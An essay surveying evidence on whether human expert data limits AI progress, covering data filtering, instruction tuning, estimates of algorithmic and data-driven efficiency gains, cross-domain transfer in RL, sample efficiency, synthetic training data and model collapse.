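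In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) looked for the point where filtering stops helping. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw web, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each, for as many passes as helped. A model with 15 million parameters never did as well when trained on the raw text as when trained on most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the raw text than with any of the five filtered versions after enough training. Some larger models even improved when the researchers added pages with the words shuffled into random order, probably because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together.

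Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and estimated that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on one standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOPs. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, and they cite a forecast that runs will reach only a tenth of that level by 2030. Although the estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, it suggests that filtering saves compute for a while but does not permanently raise what a model can learn.

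These experiments also give little evidence that experts are good at recognising useful training text. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge about 500 web pages. The filter that agreed best with their judgements produced a worse model than several filters that agreed less. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to DCLM-Baseline also lowered the trained model's average score. The researchers still used their own judgement to choose what the classifiers should imitate, but the large savings came from software sorting existing text, and hardly any came from specialists writing something new.

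### Why a few thousand labels had such a large effect

The most striking result in favour of human labels comes from post-training. In 2022, OpenAI asked people to compare models' answers to prompts like those its customers sent. They preferred the answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of human examples, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In their judgement, the human examples improved the answers more than making the model 135 times larger.

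The larger model had learned only to continue text, so it often continued an instruction instead of answering it. The human examples taught the smaller model to answer instructions helpfully. This improves the response to nearly every prompt, so a small number of examples had a large effect.

The smaller model did not know more than GPT-3. OpenAI found that this training made its models somewhat worse at several standard language tests, and it had to mix pretraining text back in to limit the damage. But people were choosing the answer they preferred, and they can easily prefer one from a model that knows less but answers the question.

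*LIMA* (2023) used far fewer examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts with answers, without reinforcement learning or comparisons between answers. Most of the examples came from forums and guides such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others. Judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

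The 1,000 examples held about 750,000 tokens, while the model's pretraining text held 1.4 trillion. That was too little text to teach it much medicine or history. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use. In a test with a smaller model, 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve the model, but more varied prompts and better answers did.

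For this kind of skill, the examples mostly drew out ability the model already had. Human data was still the bottleneck by the marginal test, because in 2022 a laboratory with GPT-3 could get a far more useful model by hiring some contractors than by training a larger one. But this bottleneck was cheap to remove, and more examples of the same kind soon stopped helping. The results support paying for the first examples of a new behaviour. They give much less support to mass-producing examples, unless general AI needs a very large number of separate behaviours.

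They also leave open what happens when the model lacks the skill. A model that has read thousands of polite answers can learn to be polite from a few demonstrations, but one that cannot keep track of a week-long project may need much more training. Judges who compare short chat answers would not notice that it lacks this skill.

### What counts as algorithmic progress?

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by the compute it saves. If an old recipe needs 10^22 FLOPs to reach some score and a new one needs 10^21, the gain is tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models and estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. People call this "algorithmic progress", but it covers everything that growth in compute does not explain, including better data. Meta's tenfold saving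 with Muse Spark is ambiguous in the same way, because the data, architecture and optimisation all changed at once.

Estimates of the total gain in efficiency are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for recent years, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

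Millidge thinks the missing explanation is mostly data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained on fairly random web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which he thinks left it much better prepared for the tests. This is a good argument that data changes scores, but the scores overstate the benefit of better data if Qwen3 improved less at other things. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the idea by using old and new training recipes on both old and new data.

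Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. The gains overlap, so how much credit each change gets depends on which is counted first. The split below assumes that both separate figures start from the 2019 pair.

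| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from the recipe | Data's share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |

Data accounts for at least half of the gain in either order, and for about 70% if the two orders are weighted equally. This supports Millidge's bet, but at a tiny scale. Grok 4's training used about 50 million times as much compute, and Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that careful data selection matters less for large models. Patel and Han add that much work on architectures was meant to keep huge training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

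Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a very different breakdown. They removed modern improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found that most saved less than half the compute. They also compared the modern Transformer with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. To reach a weak level of performance, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would have given a figure of 21.7. To reach a better level of performance, the Transformer needed 29 times less compute.

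Extending this trend to the compute of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and text multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a log scale. A few inventions that became more useful as compute grew may therefore account for much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions.

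The result is weaker evidence against Millidge than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues did not test any datasets, and they left gains from data out of their total because they judged the published estimates, which were at most threefold, too uncertain. They also measured how well models predict text, which can miss improvements in exam scores like those from FineWeb-Edu. The periods differ too, since the switch to Transformers began in 2017 and Millidge was writing mainly about the three years before 2025. The Chinchilla change could even count as data progress, since it led laboratories to train on more text. The LSTM figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because it extrapolates from runs of less than 10^17 FLOPs to budgets about 100,000 times larger.

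Better data and inventions that need scale probably each explain efficiency gains in different periods. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. But even if better data explained all of the efficiency gain, it would explain the smaller part of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about seven orders of magnitude in raw compute, compared with a little more than four in efficiency over the same period.

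Patel and Han's datasets contain no commissioned expert work. Most are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selection can only bring a dataset closer to the best material in that archive. Forethought argues that past improvements only moved data towards a "human-quality ceiling", the level of the best data that people can get from human experts and their work. This gives Wang a better argument than the past gains do, because once a laboratory has found the best existing text, someone or something has to produce anything better.

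### Are models uneven because data is uneven?

Current models can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra argues that this pattern follows the supply of data. Early models were good at recipes, gift ideas and advertisements, which are common on the web, and bad at mathematics and code until developers collected more data for both. Programmers leave an unusually full record of their work on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which keeps the finished programs, each revision and the discussion around it. Scientists publish their results but rarely the failed experiments and arguments that led to them, and von Werra expects models to remain weaker in science until someone records that process.

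Success at coding is ambiguous evidence because code is also easy to check. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so a model can practise on its own. Von Werra attributes the success of coding models to data rather than the structure of the problems, but that success fits both explanations. To tell them apart, we need tasks that have good data or are easy to check, but not both.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
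|---|---|---|
| **Much public data** | Python programming | Advice, advertisements, fiction |
| **Little public data** | A newly invented board game | Choosing which experiment to run next |

Models should do well across the top row if data is the main cause, and down the left-hand column if ease of checking is. The early models' skill at advertisements supports von Werra, because nobody had an automatic test for a good advertisement. So does the early progress in code, since OpenAI's Codex improved by learning from existing programs before training on test results became common. DeepMind's AlphaZero supports the ease-of-checking explanation, because it learned Go and chess by playing against itself, with no human games. But most work lacks the exact rules and clear winner of a board game.

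Experiments that change the data within one subject give stronger evidence, because they don't change how easy the subject is to check. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed text about a chosen subject before training models. The models got worse at predicting text on that subject, and the handicap grew with compute. Data is therefore one cause of models' uneven ability across subjects, and scaling up does not automatically repair a gap. But these experiments don't show how much a good checker could have made up for the missing text.

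A fuller test would vary both the worked examples and the automatic grading. Researchers could pick a subject such as tax calculations and train four models from the same starting point: one with extra worked examples, one with an automatic grader to practise against, one with both and one with neither. Accountants would then mark all four on new problems. If the examples helped about equally with and without the grader, that would support von Werra's explanation. If the model with only the grader did nearly as well as the model with both, worked examples would matter much less than he thinks.

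Even this test would not end the disagreement, because checking also produces data. A model can attempt a software repair many times, keep the versions that pass the tests, and train on them. Von Werra counts the results as data, and includes problems that are "impossible to verify" among the hard ones that remain. His definition is so broad that data is almost bound to be the bottleneck. But in the software example, the scarce item for a laboratory deciding what to buy would be the test, which an expert may have to write only once.

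## Does a model need data for every skill it is to have?

Wang expected each new skill to need its own data, which is why he compared general AI to curing cancer. This could mean that a skill has to appear somewhere in the material a model learns from, including its pretraining text, or that somebody has to make data for that skill on purpose. Only the second would keep experts in steady work.

The earliest evidence against the second reading dates from 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* reported that GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions at a rudimentary level, although it had been trained only to predict web text. But the web is full of translations and summaries, so GPT-2 did have examples to learn from, and the result shows only that nobody had to commission them.

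### A network and the algorithm that trains it

A network trained on chess cannot play Go, because its parameters encode how to evaluate chess positions. AlphaZero mastered both games by using the same learning algorithm to train a separate network for each.

Forethought argues that people confuse trained networks with learning algorithms when they discuss generalisation. In its view, trained networks carry over badly to new fields, while learning algorithms carry over very well. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't step in for a doctor but could have learned medicine with the same brain.

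A network that generalises to a new skill needs no data on it, while an algorithm that generalises still needs the data but not a new method. AlphaZero's algorithm, for example, still had to play millions of games of Go against itself. Wang's premise could therefore fail if networks transfer more of what they learn to new skills than he thought, or if algorithms come to need so few examples that data for a new skill costs almost nothing.

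### Why some researchers expect little transfer

Andrew Ho left OpenAI partly because models generalise poorly. He told Roytburg that models are extraordinarily good at some things and bad at closely related ones, and that the pattern only looks random. Progress has been fastest where results are easy to check, because laboratories spent their billions there. He doubts that models will soon automate AI research, because they are bad at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter.

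Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the latest models are becoming more specialised, according to The Decoder. He says they keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics, while their prose and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He argues that early language models seemed to generalise only because their training text covered so much, and that reinforcement learning then added skills where rewards were clear and data was complete. He is only about 40% confident in all this.

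The evidence on Hunt's claim is thin on both sides. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out* finds no sign that AI has made the writing people see around them more intelligent. This is consistent with AI prose having stagnated, but people may also be using good models to write more text with less care. On the other side, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes internal measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic in which lower pretraining loss accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. One general improvement therefore seems to help several fields at once, but these are mostly fields with clear right answers, so the measurements provide little evidence about prose.

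Lorica also notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. A single score like this would rise whether a model improved at everything or only at subjects that are easy to grade.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind offers a structural explanation in his position paper "LLMs can't jump", as summarised by The Decoder. He argues that models are good at deduction and at spotting patterns but can't invent a cause that no text has described. Models have produced new mathematics, and a reader's comment under DePue's essay mentions their progress on the unit-distance problem, an open question in geometry. This doesn't settle Zahavy's claim, because a proof follows from axioms and needs no guess about hidden causes.

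The best-known statement of the problem is Sutskever's remark, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* of November 2025, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He also compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and still does very well. He said that the second will probably have the better career, and that models resemble the first because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

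Sutskever suspects that laboratories make this worse by building RL environments that resemble public tests, often without meaning to. Combined with weak generalisation, that would explain why a model can pass hard exams and still fail at ordinary work. If he is right, choosing better tasks would fix part of the problem without changing how models learn.

What laboratories buy also bears on whether a model needs data for every skill. *Thoughts on AI progress* (Dec 2025) argues that a company would not train a model in advance to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides if it expected the model to pick up such skills at work. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* likewise describes the work of improving models as piecemeal. This is decent evidence of what laboratories expect in the near term, but weaker evidence of what is possible, since a company with customers waiting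 would pay for training in slide-making now even if it expected a better method in two years.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Outsiders can't tell from commercial models whether a model needs data for every skill, because they don't know what data those models were trained on. Small open models allow a cleaner experiment. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, each on 5,000 problems from a different subject. They then tested every copy on all four subjects. One subject was knights and knaves, logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

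| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | **25.7** | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | **27.3** | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 24.2 | 13.4 | **76.6** | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | **26.7** |

In maths, training on a different subject produced 71 to 94% of the gain from training on maths itself. On knights-and-knaves puzzles, it produced only 5 to 17% of the gain from training on the puzzles. The model trained on those puzzles scored 97.7%, and none of the others scored above 33%. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and very few puzzles. Training on another subject could then help the model use mathematics it had already learned, but could not teach it what was missing from that data. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results in the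 table well.

Part of what carried over from maths training to the science test was probably just the habit of answering in the right form. Guessing among the four options on each question would score 25%, but the untrained model scored about 10%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could read. Maths training raised its score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing.

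In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared RL with imitation, in which the model copies finished answers. They trained the same base model in each run, using 5,000 examples or prompts. They found that the gains on a standard maths test came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
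|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| RL on maths problems | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RL on chat prompts | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Imitating maths solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Imitating chat answers | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

RL on maths raised the coding score by 24 points, although the maths problems contained almost no programming. RL on chat prompts did about as well on both maths and coding. On the chat test, however, maths training brought less than half the improvement that chat training did, and more data of the same kind didn't help. A comparison model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many fields, scored 30.3 on that test.

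The chat run still relied on human judgement, because a reward model trained on people's preferences scored its answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that such a model may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like. One set of human ratings can therefore help in subjects that the raters never considered.

The last two rows of the table are some evidence against Wang's view. Models learn from recorded reasoning by imitating it, and here imitation transferred poorly and even lowered the maths score. The examples came from public collections, so better ones from hired experts might have done less harm. But *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found something similar. It trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then gave it a general maths test whose problems were not in the training data. The score rose from 13% to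 55% after imitation, largely because the model had learned the expected answer format, and then to 65% after RL. The paper credits the transfer to the RL stage.

Which subjects transfer seems to depend on the model and the test. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy that theory can guarantee, which is a stricter standard than a measured score. Training on maths raised this minimum in every other subject. SQL, the language for querying databases, was the most isolated subject. Maths was the hardest to improve by training on other subjects, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found.

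Apparent transfer can also be memory. General models can now predict the structures of proteins, a job that used to require specialised programs such as AlphaFold. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (2026), Ouyang tested one of Anthropic's models with controls for memorisation. He argues that the model recalls what it learned from biological training data rather than working out the structures.

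At least for small models, these experiments rule out the strong version of Wang's premise, that every skill needs its own post-training data. Practice in one subject can bring out abilities in another that the model already gained in pretraining. The knights and knaves result supports a weaker version, in which only skills that are rare in the pretraining text need their own data. The demand for expert-made tasks would then depend on how much valuable work rarely appears in public text.

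### A child's words and a model's tokens

A person has heard or read roughly 100 million words by adolescence. A large training set in 2026 holds about 30 trillion tokens, or 22.5 trillion words, which is about 225,000 times as many. DePue writes that a person can learn a new topic from one textbook, while a model may need the equivalent of hundreds.

The ratio leaves out almost everything a child perceives. A child who is awake 14 hours a day is awake for about 220 million seconds in twelve years. Villalobos and colleagues counted a second of video as 30 tokens. At that rate, the child takes in about 6.6 billion tokens, which cuts the ratio to about 4,500. Neuroscientists have estimated that the retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over twelve years that comes to about 280 terabytes, more than twice the 120 terabytes in 30 trillion tokens of text.

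The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. But most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children blind from birth still learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason people learn language from so few words.

Evolution is another possible explanation for how people learn skills from so little data. Sutskever accepts that it gave people a large head start in vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever recalls that he could already recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. He doubts that evolution also explains how people learn language, mathematics and programming. His argument is convincing for programming, which is too recent for evolution to have shaped people's talent for it. It is less convincing for speech, which people have used for at least tens of thousands of years.

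The size of the genome also limits what evolution could have passed on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is tiny next to a training set. That is too small for a store of examples but could well be enough for a good learning algorithm. Sutskever concludes that people are proof that better machine learning is possible. He cautions that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case some of the brain's efficiency may come from compute.

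The comparison is unfair to models in one respect, because frontier models know far more than any fifteen-year-old, including dozens of languages, law, chemistry and medicine. Sutskever replies that teenagers understand what they do know more deeply, and would not make the mistakes that models make.

### Attempts to learn from less

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition begun in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about as many words as a child has encountered by adolescence. On the competition's tests, which include judging which of two sentences is grammatical, the first year's winning designs outscored models trained on trillions of words. Grammar evidently doesn't require that much text. In 2024, entries that used more compute tended to do better, and none of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own baselines. Adding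 vision is not an easy way to help a model learn more from limited text, at least with current methods.

The training methods that Kim and colleagues combined had the same effect as training on 5.17 times as much text. Closing a 300,000-fold gap would take nearly eight improvements of that size, with their gains multiplied together. Researchers might find them, but nobody has shown that gains of this kind multiply in this way.

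Models can already learn much faster in another way, by using new information in their context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. This doesn't change the model's parameters. If someone pastes in two examples of a company's invented filing codes, the model will often code a third document correctly. Forethought considers this much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch, but sees some big weaknesses. One is that whatever the model worked out is lost when the session ends, unless something saves it as text. Forethought thinks the method would need to let a model build up internal representations as it goes, instead of keeping only a list of words.

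*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* questions whether sample efficiency is a single ability. Learning to drive, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard maths problem all require learning from little data, but they may have little else in common. If so, a model could learn quickly within its context window but learn everything else slowly, and a figure such as 300,000 doesn't describe a single deficiency that researchers could fix.

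Software around the model can help too. *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, 2026) argues that Transformers are still poor at combining familiar skills to solve new problems, and that each new field will need its own data until this changes. The paper's partial remedy is a harness, a program that breaks up a task and calls the model on the pieces. A good harness makes each piece resemble something from training, even when the whole task is longer or comes from another field. The model then has to generalise less, though its own ability to generalise is no better. In the paper's experiments, what the model learned with a harness carried over to tasks with a similar structure.

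### Learning on the job

Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people into imagining a system that already knows how to do every job. Humans would not meet that standard, since they lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who can become a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would not need expert data on medicine before its release, because it could learn afterward at a hospital willing to train it.

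Sutskever expects part of the answer to be people's built-in sense of how well they are doing. A learner driver notices at once that a turn went badly, whereas in the simplest form of RL a model may take thousands of steps before a grader scores the result. A "value function", which estimates partway through whether an attempt is going well, would let a model learn sooner. He thinks this would save time and compute but would not by itself fix generalisation.

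A model that keeps learning new skills also has to retain the old ones. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on maths, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. When they trained it on maths first and science second, its science score ended at 40.8%. A laboratory can choose the order of its training data or mix the subjects, but a model that learns while in use has to handle tasks in whatever order they arrive.

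Businesses have started to pay for a cruder version. The start-up Engram raised $98 million to help companies retrain general models for their own purposes, according to benn's *The frontier fails the Turing test*. Each use still requires its own data, but the customer supplies it, and nobody has to hire experts to create it.

### What nobody wrote down

DePue replies that even a perfectly efficient learner can't replace data that doesn't exist, and that a great deal of knowledge is only in people's heads or inside organisations. He believes that models would be as good at accounting as they are at software if their data covered accounting as well as it covers software.

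He is clearly right about arbitrary facts. An accounts clerk might keep the books open until the fifth of each month because one warehouse always sends its invoices late, and no amount of reasoning from accounting textbooks would reveal that. He is right about nature too. Ho told Roytburg that "you can't reason your way to phenomena", and the reader who brought up the unit-distance problem adds that data on what happens inside a cell is sparse. But experts don't have the answers about nature either. Somebody has to run the experiments, and paying biologists to write out their reasoning would not replace them.

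The reply is much weaker for Wang's own example, the financial analyst whose reasoning nobody recorded. The finished spreadsheets and the rules of accounting still exist. A good enough learner could try different ways of building a spreadsheet until it found one that gave consistent results, and might find a better method than the analyst's. Judgement is an intermediate case. An editor may be unable to explain why she cut a paragraph, but a learner who watched her cut a few hundred would begin to see a pattern.

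Even the clerk's late invoices don't require a large dataset. A new employee learns about them when a colleague mentions them once. If a model could do the same, the fact would never have to enter a training set. Today's models often need many examples to learn a new practice, so laboratories collect recordings in bulk. DePue's argument shows that some information must come from people, but how much depends on how efficiently the model learns.

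Forethought estimates that about 300 years of recorded experience would be enough for a model to learn an occupation, if it learned as efficiently as a person. A thousand people in that occupation could produce this much by recording their screens and surroundings for four months. For a role that only one person holds, the model would have to shadow that person, as an apprentice does.

Companies might not allow this, since a model that learned their methods could pass them on to competitors. Forethought expects exclusive deals, in which the trained model works only for the company that supplied the data. A reader of DePue's essay suggests designing models to learn inside the company and send nothing back to the lab. The company would keep its advantage, but the lab would have to teach the next customer's model from the beginning.

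## Can models write their own training data?

Where companies won't share records of how their people work, a laboratory can ask a model to write examples instead, which costs very little. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite web pages into 486 billion tokens of new text. This took about 14,700 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $44,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Paying people to type the same amount of text would cost about $780 million at the speed and wage that Kandpal and Raffel assumed.

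Wang agreed that such synthetic data was useful but expected it to stop helping once it had perhaps tripled a laboratory's existing data. Testing that claim requires knowing how models write the text and what makes it useful.

### How a model writes training text

Rephrasing starts from a real document. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The model rewrites the sentence but keeps the place, the year and both quantities. A laboratory does this for millions or billions of pages, throws out bad rewrites and mixes the rest with the originals. Niklaus and colleagues found that changing the format helps more than changing the wording. Models trained on pages rewritten as maths problems, tables,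 tutorials or lists of questions and answers beat those trained on DCLM's filtered web text. Rewriting the pages in an encyclopedia's style did not help.

A model can also write new training examples based on a document. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset that the French company Pleias built this way from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model reads a passage and writes a question about it, following randomly chosen instructions on the type of question, its difficulty, its language and the imagined user. Another model receives the question, the passage and a related passage, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the trained model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently. The process turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of training data.

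Giving a model source text to work from keeps its output varied. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, von Werra reports that when he asked Claude for four short stories about a historic event without source text, three were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. But output based on a source isn't always faithful to it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) found that only 35% of a small model's question-and-answer texts were faithful to their sources. Training the model with a reward for faithfulness raised this to 96%.

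In rejection sampling, a lab collects many answers to each problem and trains a model only on those that pass a check. For software repairs, the check can be whether the repaired code passes its tests.

In distillation, a weaker model is trained to imitate a stronger one's answers. Rephrasing also involves some distillation if the model doing the rewriting has more knowledge than the model trained on its output.

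### What can a model add to what it has read?

The main objection to synthetic data is that a model's output holds no information about the world beyond its training data and its prompt. Information theory has an exact version, called the data-processing inequality. If W is the state of the world, D the training data, P the prompt and Y the output, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D, P)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Random sampling makes the outputs more varied, but it adds no facts. Wang was making this point informally when he told ChinaTalk that synthetic data brings no "new information content".

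The inequality is correct, but synthetic data can still help. A source document in the prompt can supply facts that the model never learned. A checker can also add information after the model has written its answer. If an accountant writes tests for tax programs, the tests contain some of her knowledge, and keeping only the programs that pass transfers part of it to the training set.

Extra computation also helps, because the inequality doesn't account for the effort of working something out. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would need a while to find them. A text that lists the factors adds no information in this technical sense, but it saves the learner the calculation. Proofs and worked solutions are useful for the same reason.

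Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 20% of the time, and a laboratory samples 16 answers to each problem and uses a perfect checker to pick out the correct ones. The chance that all 16 are wrong is 0.8^16, or 2.8%, so the laboratory gets at least one correct answer to about 97% of the problems. It can then train the next model on these answers, even though the current model is usually wrong.

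This works only if the successes are spread across the problems. A model that always solves the same fifth of them and never the rest is also right 20% of the time, but sampling it 16 times solves no additional problems. The results also depend on the checker, and the last column below shows what happens if it passes every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones.

| Chance that one answer is right | At least one right answer in 16 | Share of kept answers that are right, with the faulty checker |
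|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 20% | 97% | 83% |
| 5% | 56% | 51% |
| 1% | 15% | 17% |

On the hardest problems, most of what the faulty checker accepts is wrong. But with a good checker, one round of training can make the next more productive. If training raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the chance of finding a solution in the next 16 attempts rises from 15% to 56%. Wang told Thompson that one model's output could not improve the best model. That claim is too strong for work that a program can check reliably, but it may hold for work that nobody knows how to check.

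### Model collapse

Many researchers expected models to get worse if they were trained on other models' text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

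Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model then writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and later generations can't recover it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. In a simplified mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Adding to the data keeps the error below 1.65 times that of the first generation, however many generations follow. Tramel likewise attributes collapse to replacing old data in every generation and says that mixing in real data prevents it. Laboratories have no reason to delete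 their human text, so the original experiment is a poor model of what they do.

More pessimistic theoretical work held that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Rephrased web text caused no sign of collapse. But textbooks that a model wrote from little more than keywords raised the loss in many subjects, especially in small training runs, much as the theory predicted. The experiment covered only one generation of synthetic data, so it can't rule out damage that builds up over several generations.

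### The best mixture

Kang and colleagues got the best results when about 30% of the training text was rephrased and the rest was ordinary web text. In larger runs, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster. Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixtures beat purely synthetic text, but their best mixtures were 60 to 80% synthetic.

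The two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted text from ordinary human sources, which favours training on more of that text. Niklaus and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, many with questions like those in the rewritten pages. Pages rewritten as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on two tests of common sense. Kang and colleagues also used unfiltered web pages as their natural text, while Niklaus and colleagues used a high-quality selection. The exact share of synthetic text may not matter much, because every mixture Niklaus and colleagues tried, from 10 to 90% synthetic, beat their baseline.

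Pleias trained its models on synthetic text alone. With the same compute, its 600-million-parameter model beat versions trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, but it did much worse than a rival of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge. In a comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, the Pleias dataset scored 10.0 and DCLM scored 13.8. The dataset was built from 58,698 articles, but the models that wrote it had learned from far more human text, so the results don't show that so little is enough.

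Most of the benefit of rephrasing seems to come from the source pages and the new format. If it came mainly from the rewriting model's own knowledge, larger models should produce much better data. Niklaus and colleagues found little improvement beyond 1 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found none beyond 8 billion.

Variety also matters more than neatness. When asked to turn pages into maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the format every time, while a SmolLM2 model gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models trained on the SmolLM2 text still performed better. Niklaus and colleagues think this is because Qwen3's problems were too alike, with 115 out of 1,000 starting with the same words.

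### What laboratories use

Synthetic text is now a normal part of pretraining. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI, the makers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have all reported substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-6 Astra's training data was synthetic, though developers of open models disclose more.

| Model or dataset | Synthetic text | Total |
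|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) | about 400 billion tokens | about 40% of the training mix |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (2024) | 1.9 trillion | 6.3 trillion |
| Arcee's Trinity Large (2026) | more than 8 trillion generated | 17 trillion trained on, from a mix of 20 trillion |

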